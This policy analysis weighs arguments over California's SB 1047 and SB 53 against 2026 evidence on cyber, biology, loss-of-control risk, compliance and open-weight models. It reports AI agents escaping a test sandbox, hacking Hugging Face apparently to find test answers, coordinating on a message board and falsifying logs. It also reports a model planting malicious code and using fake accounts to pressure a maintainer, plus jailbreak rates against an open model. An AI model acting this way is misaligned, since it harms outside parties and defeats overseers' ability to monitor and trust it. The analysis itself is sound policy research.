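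| Little added risk | Models add little to what people can already do with search engines and ordinary software | Trials in which people do dangerous tasks better with a model, or models doing things that existing tools can't |
| Thin evidence | Nobody knows enough to choose the right remedy | Reliable tests, or incidents that investigators understand well enough to say what would have prevented them |
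| Diverted attention | Worry about catastrophes takes effort away from present harms | Signs that concern and legislation about present harms held up in the meantime |

The California Chamber of Commerce used the second version against SB 53, asking legislators to count only risks beyond those of older technology. Anthropic accepted that the danger was real but used the third in 2024 because it thought nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Lofgren used the fourth when she told Wiener to concentrate on discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

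### Cyberattacks

The evidence has changed most for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities, which according to CSIS were spread across major operating systems. This counts against the claim that models add little, since a search engine can't find a flaw that nobody has written about. The findings aren't evidence of harm, because the systems' maintainers can also use them to fix the flaws.

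The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, did harm someone. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

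Other developers had similar failures. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed intrusions by theirs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

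In a separate incident in July, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, so a model's belief that it was in an exercise is unlikely to fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

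How much of this refutes the "no precedent" version of the argument depends on what counts as a precedent. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both a listed kind of event and a minimum scale of harm. Models have now carried out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developers' control, which are two of the listed kinds. But nobody has reported a death from these incidents, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

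Critics can still truthfully say that AI has never caused a catastrophe as these bills define it, but two years without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance were 10 percent a year, which most people would find intolerable, there would be an 81 percent chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe.

The argument that the models add little risk beyond older tools is easier to defend, because OpenAI had turned off the filters that a criminal using the public product would have to get past. But the comparison with older tools doesn't fit these incidents well, because no human attacker was using the models as a tool, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

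Much less is known about what would have prevented the attack than about what happened. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

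The evidence for choosing a remedy is still thin, partly because the company decided what outsiders could examine. That is a reason to require more access rather than wait.

### Biology

In biology, the claim that models add little has held up better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than either side had during the fight over SB 1047, because it measured what people could do in a laboratory rather than how well a model answered quiz questions.

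The trial's null result counts against a dramatic effect on novices, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one. If the two groups were about equal in size, and 8 people finished the tasks without a model and 15 with one, the success rate would have nearly doubled, yet the difference would not be significant on a standard statistical test. The trial also didn't include people with biological training, who might get more out of a model, and the models it used were more than a year old by December 2026.

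An older demonstration suggests the risks were not entirely speculative. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers in 2022 easily repurposed a drug-design AI system to propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Turning such a design into a weapon would take much more work. The system was also a specialised tool, not a general-purpose frontier model, so the example supports Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored dangerous small models rather than the case for frontier bills.

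### Loss of control

The incidents of 2026 show that developers can temporarily lose control of their models, but not how likely a model is to escape control irreversibly.

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also suspected that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

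An opponent of regulation can fairly quote METR's best guess, but it is reassuring only while AI capabilities remain limited, and the industry is spending enormous sums to increase them. Unless safeguards also improve, the same reasoning will eventually lead to a less reassuring conclusion.

METR's doubts also change what the "thin evidence" version implies. Critics in 2024 cited poor tests as a reason not to believe warnings, but by 2026 poor tests were equally a reason to doubt a developer's reassurances. The agents in the OpenAI incident had also falsified parts of their activity logs, which are among the records a company would use to check on its agents.

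### Attention to present harms

Swoboda and colleagues set out the diverted-attention argument step by step. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects are then supposed to distract from harms that AI already causes.

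Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these steps. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives tend to dominate policy debates in many industries, including ones where they play risks down. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on deepfakes, which is roughly the opposite of what the argument implies. They concede that some trade-off can exist, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little about larger risks.

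One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it's useful that other researchers have tested part of the question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. People who read warnings of catastrophe remained concerned about current problems. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

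That finding concerns individuals. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, money and regulatory attention. In February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme while investigating xAI over sexual images made without people's consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Later that year his office also pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A legislative committee has limited time, but in Bonta's office, at least, the two subjects don't seem to have crowded each other out.

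Experts disagree about which harms should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8 percent of the experts chose it, about twice the 12.5 percent that each risk would have received if they had chosen at random. Concentration of power and disinformation followed closely.

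The parts of the speculative-risk argument that still hold are therefore mostly about remedies. A legislator who doubts that models help novices in a laboratory, or that anyone knows which safeguards work, has a reason not to write particular safeguards into law, but little reason to oppose disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to escape this dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. It also says that formerly hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". The paper's advisory group included Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 because he wanted policy to follow known facts and who has since joined OpenAI.

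### How companies complied with SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and produced less evidence in its first year than its supporters had hoped. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go beyond or differ from the legal requirements.

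Keeping two documents is sensible if a company wants to experiment with its own policy. It also means the promises in the voluntary policy don't become legally binding the way those in the compliance framework do.

xAI's framework, at the other extreme, is cursory. Bullock sees this as a drawback of a light-touch statute, which lets a company address each required subject without saying anything meaningful about it.

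OpenAI's experience suggests that vague promises may even be safer for a company. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made binding. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk. Whether or not the allegation is correct, a watchdog can make one like it only against a company that has promised something specific, and critics have much less to check in a cursory framework.

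The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Late amendments had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that legislators had not intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

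Legislators had helped create this gap. One of the September 2025 amendments listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Without that amendment, OpenAI might well have had to report the attack. The signed law still covers deception by a model that has hurt nobody, but KQED notes that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

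Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", a disclosure law that had taken effect seven months earlier. She didn't accuse any particular company of breaking it.

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November (Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). His office alleged in a press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

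SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but older consumer-protection laws also forbid deceiving the public, so a state can start questioning an AI company without a frontier law. Alabama has no such law, yet the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 states. This supports those who said that existing law would still reach AI companies. But these officials acted after the attack became public, and general law doesn't require developers to send them regular reports on what happens during testing.

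OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to improve security throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law.

The proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack well but would probably not cover the UK test, in which a model tried to slip malicious code into a software project. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that OpenAI also backed four California bills in September, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors.

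### Whether companies left

The innovation-flight argument also contains several predictions. Companies might move away, investors might put their money elsewhere, developers might withhold products, or startups might suffer from the cost. Each prediction needs different evidence, and one can come true without the others.

Relocation is the easiest prediction to check, and there is no sign of an exodus among the companies that SB 53 mainly regulates. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, Bullock wrote that most of the relevant employees of frontier AI companies lived in California. KQED still described OpenAI as based in San Francisco that month. Six months is too short to rule out more gradual moves, such as a company opening its next office in another state. But the 2024 warnings that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state seemed to be about more than a gradual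 shift in hiring.

The effect on investment is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Businesses growing that fast rarely struggle to attract investment, but revenue is only indirect evidence of it, and these two companies' revenue is weak evidence about smaller ones. A boom this large could also hide a real loss. If AI investment had doubled overall but SB 53 had reduced California's amount by a tenth, the state would still have ended up with 80 percent more than before. A fair test would compare California's share of new AI funding with that of states without a frontier law, before and after January 2026.

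Developers withheld products in 2026, but for other reasons. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it could do, and later suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the federal export directive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. Both companies have since released newer models to the public, Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra.

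SB 53's requirements caused none of those delays. The export directive did keep products off the market, as some people had warned regulators would, but it was a federal measure.

The burden on startups can't have been large, because SB 53's thresholds exclude nearly all of them. A stronger law could change this. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if OpenAI's proposed monitoring rules eventually applied to more companies, they could push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and protect OpenAI from competition. His warning is more credible because his company specialises in systems for controlling AI and might gain customers from such rules. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

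Public statements about cost mostly concern the precautions themselves. OpenAI said that better security for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It did this work to make its tests safer after its models had escaped, and SB 53 had not required it. Writing a framework and filing summaries is presumably much cheaper, especially for a company like Anthropic that already published similar documents.

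### Why SB 53 can't settle the argument about SB 1047

Most of the 2024 predictions were about what would happen if SB 1047 became law. It didn't, so the fact that companies stayed doesn't by itself refute them. SB 53 also can't show whether SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty or release ban would have driven companies away, because it has none of them.

The experience since January does count against people who made the same prediction about SB 53 itself. Chamber of Progress warned in 2025 that the bill could push AI development out of the state or abroad, and nothing so far suggests that it did. This evidence is imperfect, because Congress and the White House were trying to override state AI laws for most of the period, and a company that expected SB 53 to be overridden had little reason to move its headquarters because of it.

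OpenAI's remarks about cost may be the best clue to what a stricter law would have meant. They suggest that opponents were right to expect serious precautions to slow research. But OpenAI took those precautions without a law, after an attack that embarrassed it, and then asked California to make its competitors monitor their models too. If a company would eventually have taken precautions anyway, a law requiring them adds only the expense of taking them sooner.

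Supporters of SB 1047 have also made untested claims. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. But the report would have come too late to help stop the attack, because Hugging Face had already stopped it before OpenAI knew whose models were responsible.

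It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to guard against such losses of control. OpenAI would have needed an auditor from 2026 and a safety protocol before that. However, many of the bill's safeguards had to be in place before a model's release, and this attack began in an internal test that included an unreleased model. An auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, but if the safety protocol didn't cover it, the auditor might have just confirmed that the company was following the protocol.

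A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That seems plausible for audits, which Illinois will require from January 2028. Unless Congress overrides the Illinois law first, companies will then have to decide whether to leave a state to avoid yearly audits. Their decisions will be the first direct test of the argument, made earlier in California, that regulation would drive companies away.

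## The standing of open-weight models after SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 also predicted that developers would stop publishing the weights of their best models if the bill passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested. In July 2024 the most capable open model came from Meta, which lobbied against the bill. By December 2026 the most capable was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the argument about open models had largely moved from state legislatures to Washington.

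### Why the objection faded in the states

The simplest explanation is that legislators removed the clauses open-source developers disliked. SB 53 and the final New York and Illinois laws have no shutdown requirement and no duty of care covering derivative models. Wiener ended one social media message announcing his amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Without those clauses, SB 53's opponents had only narrow objections about open models.

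New York's RAISE Act is a rough test of this explanation. The bill still banned releasing unreasonably risky models when the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the AI Alliance campaigned against it. So at least one group that speaks for open developers still opposed a bill that included a release ban.

The state laws' $500 million revenue test explains only part of the change in the debate over open-weight models after SB 1047. It spares volunteer groups like EleutherAI and almost every startup, but SB 1047's cost threshold had already spared nearly all of them. In 2024 they mainly feared losing the models they downloaded from rich companies, and a revenue test doesn't spare Meta, Google or Amazon. It mostly helps a well-funded laboratory with little revenue that wants to train a frontier model and give it away.

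The compute threshold may do more to keep open models outside the state laws. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to an entry in Raschka's model gallery that lists Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, at 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. A model like this uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so training it takes much less compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, Ergo would have needed about 300 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 used about 15 trillion. This is only a rough guide, because later rounds of training also count towards the total and can use a lot of compute. Still, Ergo could well fall outside all three state laws even though Amazon easily passes the revenue test.

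The companies publishing weights also changed. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares models by their average score on four benchmarks, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 86 in July 2024. By December, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta had the money and local standing to lobby in Sacramento over its own models, whereas a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek has less reason to try and would probably be less welcome.

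These causes are hard to separate completely because they all took effect within about a year. The evidence is strongest for the removal of the disputed clauses, but the change of publishers better explains why the argument came back in Washington in a different form.

### The China version of the argument

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 mostly argued that it would hurt startups and researchers by cutting off their supply of models. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, they could argue that China would supply the models instead.

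The Trump administration took up this view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told federal agencies to encourage open models, partly because they could become global standards. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its models. The following month OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said that before release it had fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that even this version fell short of its "high" risk level. This is close to the test that SB 1047 would have required for modified models, a test some critics had called impossible to carry out responsibly. However, OpenAI was assessing its own model, and someone may later find a better way to modify it.

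Meta moved in the other direction. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The China argument has a sound premise. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines will take the best one it can get, and if Americans don't publish one, it will probably use a Chinese one. Regulation's role in this is much less clear. No American law stopped Meta from publishing its models, yet Meta lost its lead and grew more cautious. SB 53, the signed RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't ban any release, though a ban might have made things worse near the frontier.

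By July 2026 officials in Washington were weighing a ban on Chinese models, and companies that use open weights had to defend access to those models. The usual argument for open weights, in which American reliance on Chinese models is the harm to avoid, was awkward for them because a startup that has built its product on Kimi wants to keep using it. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, said a ban would set an awful precedent, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

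In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose publicly their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

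### What the open-source groups asked for

Hugging Face and Mozilla, which had written to Wiener about SB 1047 clause by clause, signed a different kind of letter, on open weights, on 24 July 2026. Its 25 original signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026), none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

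Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including EleutherAI, GitHub, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

The signatories asked policymakers to pay for computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, interpreted the last request as a warning that restrictions could drive users to Chinese systems, although the letter never mentions China. The signatories also defended distillation and wanted narrow laws against unlawful copying instead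 of broad limits on the technique.

The letter doesn't name SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act either, and someone could sign it while supporting or opposing any of them. Its call for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" fits laws that make developers publish their test results, but those laws also require safety frameworks before anyone has been hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's preference for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the letter was clearly meant to head off federal limits on open models, and that worrying about such limits was reasonable after the government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5.

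The signatories also conceded more than many opponents of SB 1047 had. "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control," they wrote, adding that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In 2024, open-source developers had mostly cited this to argue that the law shouldn't hold them responsible for other people's changes. It is equally a reason to be careful before publishing the weights, as SB 1047's supporters had said.

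### How far behind are open models?

Raschka measures how far an open model trails closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general capability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, with 323, was 177 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

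These figures depend a good deal on the measurement date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day afterwards although neither model had changed. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the models anyone can download and those inside the leading companies is therefore probably longer than three months.

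The gap between open and closed models looks wider for cyberattacks than for general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI built for cybersecurity. In October, the best open model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general capability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

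The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Its previous estimate for open models was six to ten months. The British and Epoch figures come from different tests of different models, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a trend.

Legislators can use these numbers to judge how long restricting a closed model delays the spread of its capabilities. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 so that defenders could use it first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". A five-month head start helps people fix software, but a policy that relies on keeping a capability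 private for years will fail.

### How the laws treat published weights

None of the three state laws has an open-source exemption like the one the EU gives smaller models. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, explains that the bill's rules apply to large developers whether or not they publish their weights, and the signed law works the same way. Gluck's comparison of SB 53 and the RAISE Act shows that under both laws, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. Posting the weights online therefore triggers the transparency report, just as opening a chatbot to the public does.

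The laws make one allowance for openness. A developer must describe how it secures its "unreleased" weights, so this duty ends when it publishes them. New York also exempts universities' academic research, but SB 53 does not. In Illinois, a large developer of open models would need the yearly audit like any other large developer.

The $50 million revenue floor in the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would help a small open laboratory more than the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with those laws describes no separate rules for open weights. The FRONTIER Act kept the draft's licensed evaluators, and the main open question is what they could achieve once a company has published a model. If they find a weakness before release, the company can still fix it, but after release they can only warn people.

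The White House's voluntary testing programme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the programme leaves out models that nobody can recall after their release.

### Duties that are hard to carry out after release

| Duty | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
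|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Reporting incidents | Has records of how people used the model | Usually learns of harm from others |
| Promises to monitor users or withdraw a model | Can keep them | Cannot keep them for other people's copies |
| Order to stop a model (proposed, not enacted) | Can switch it off | Can only take down its own copy |

Suppose a large developer publishes the weights of a frontier model in March. In June, someone abroad removes its safeguards, runs it on private machines and uses it in an attack that injures 60 people. If the model were closed, the developer could search its records, close the account and look for similar attempts. With open weights, it may learn that its model was involved only from the news, and only if investigators identify the model.

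The reporting deadlines start only once the developer discovers an incident or, in New York, reasonably believes there was one, so a developer that doesn't know about an incident wouldn't break the law by not reporting it. This makes the duty easy for developers of open models to meet, but the state also learns less from their reports. California's channel for reports from the public could help if a company hosting the model notices something before its developer does.

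One kind of incident reportable under SB 53 hardly applies to open models. The statute, as printed in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), lists "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, if someone gets hurt as a result. When a licence lets anyone download and modify a model, doing so isn't unauthorised. An attack using a modified copy would be reportable only under another heading, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

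A developer that publishes weights can also make promises in its safety framework that it can't keep. If it promises to monitor all its models for misuse, or to withdraw any that turn out to be dangerous, it won't be able to do so for the open ones. It would be sensible to write separate commitments for open releases and take most of the precautions before publication.

Proposals to let officials block dangerous models raise the hardest problem. Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's November principles could each stop a company from publishing weights, but neither could remove copies that thousands of people already had. Officials would therefore have to block a model before its release, when the evidence of danger is usually weakest.

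### The case for special treatment, and the replies

A company can correct a mistake in a closed model by improving a filter overnight, cutting off a user, or suspending the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can do this for published weights, and people can remove whatever safeguards came with them. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio argued that forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service was "a trivial box-checking exercise" against harm that might be irreversible (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*).

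Two years later, the debate could draw on test results as well as principle. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques didn't work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic made this comparison and sells the Claude models, so the comparison needs some independent support. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, provides a little. It found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help with developing cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 might resist some manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

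Open-source developers often reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, applied this argument to Mythos in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the model's weights had become public in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of the predicted disaster.

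Then a wave of serious software vulnerabilities emerged, which people nicknamed "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted that he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that companies were working hard to repair their software. So far the problems had mostly affected people running large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, though it covers only a couple of months.

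Marginal risk also differs between releases. Ergo was about three months behind Kimi when it came out, so it probably gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. If Amazon had released the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, the capabilities available to anyone would have advanced by about three months in general, and perhaps by six or seven in cyberattacks. The China argument is strongest for models like Ergo and weakest for an American open model well ahead of every Chinese one.

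Another reply is that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who called this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on whether the defender has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, as Hugging Face does and most hospitals don't.

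The signatories of the July letter added that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that a company might miss or keep quiet about. Open weights do help with this, because researchers can study them directly and repeat one another's tests without asking permission. But a developer could give selected researchers access to a dangerous model's weights without publishing them, so the need for outside research is a better argument for giving researchers access than for unrestricted release.

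Their worry about concentrated power is harder to address that way. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight after the export directive, but a business running Kimi on its own machines could not have lost it like that, because nobody else can turn it off. This is why such a business values the open model and also why safety groups fear it.
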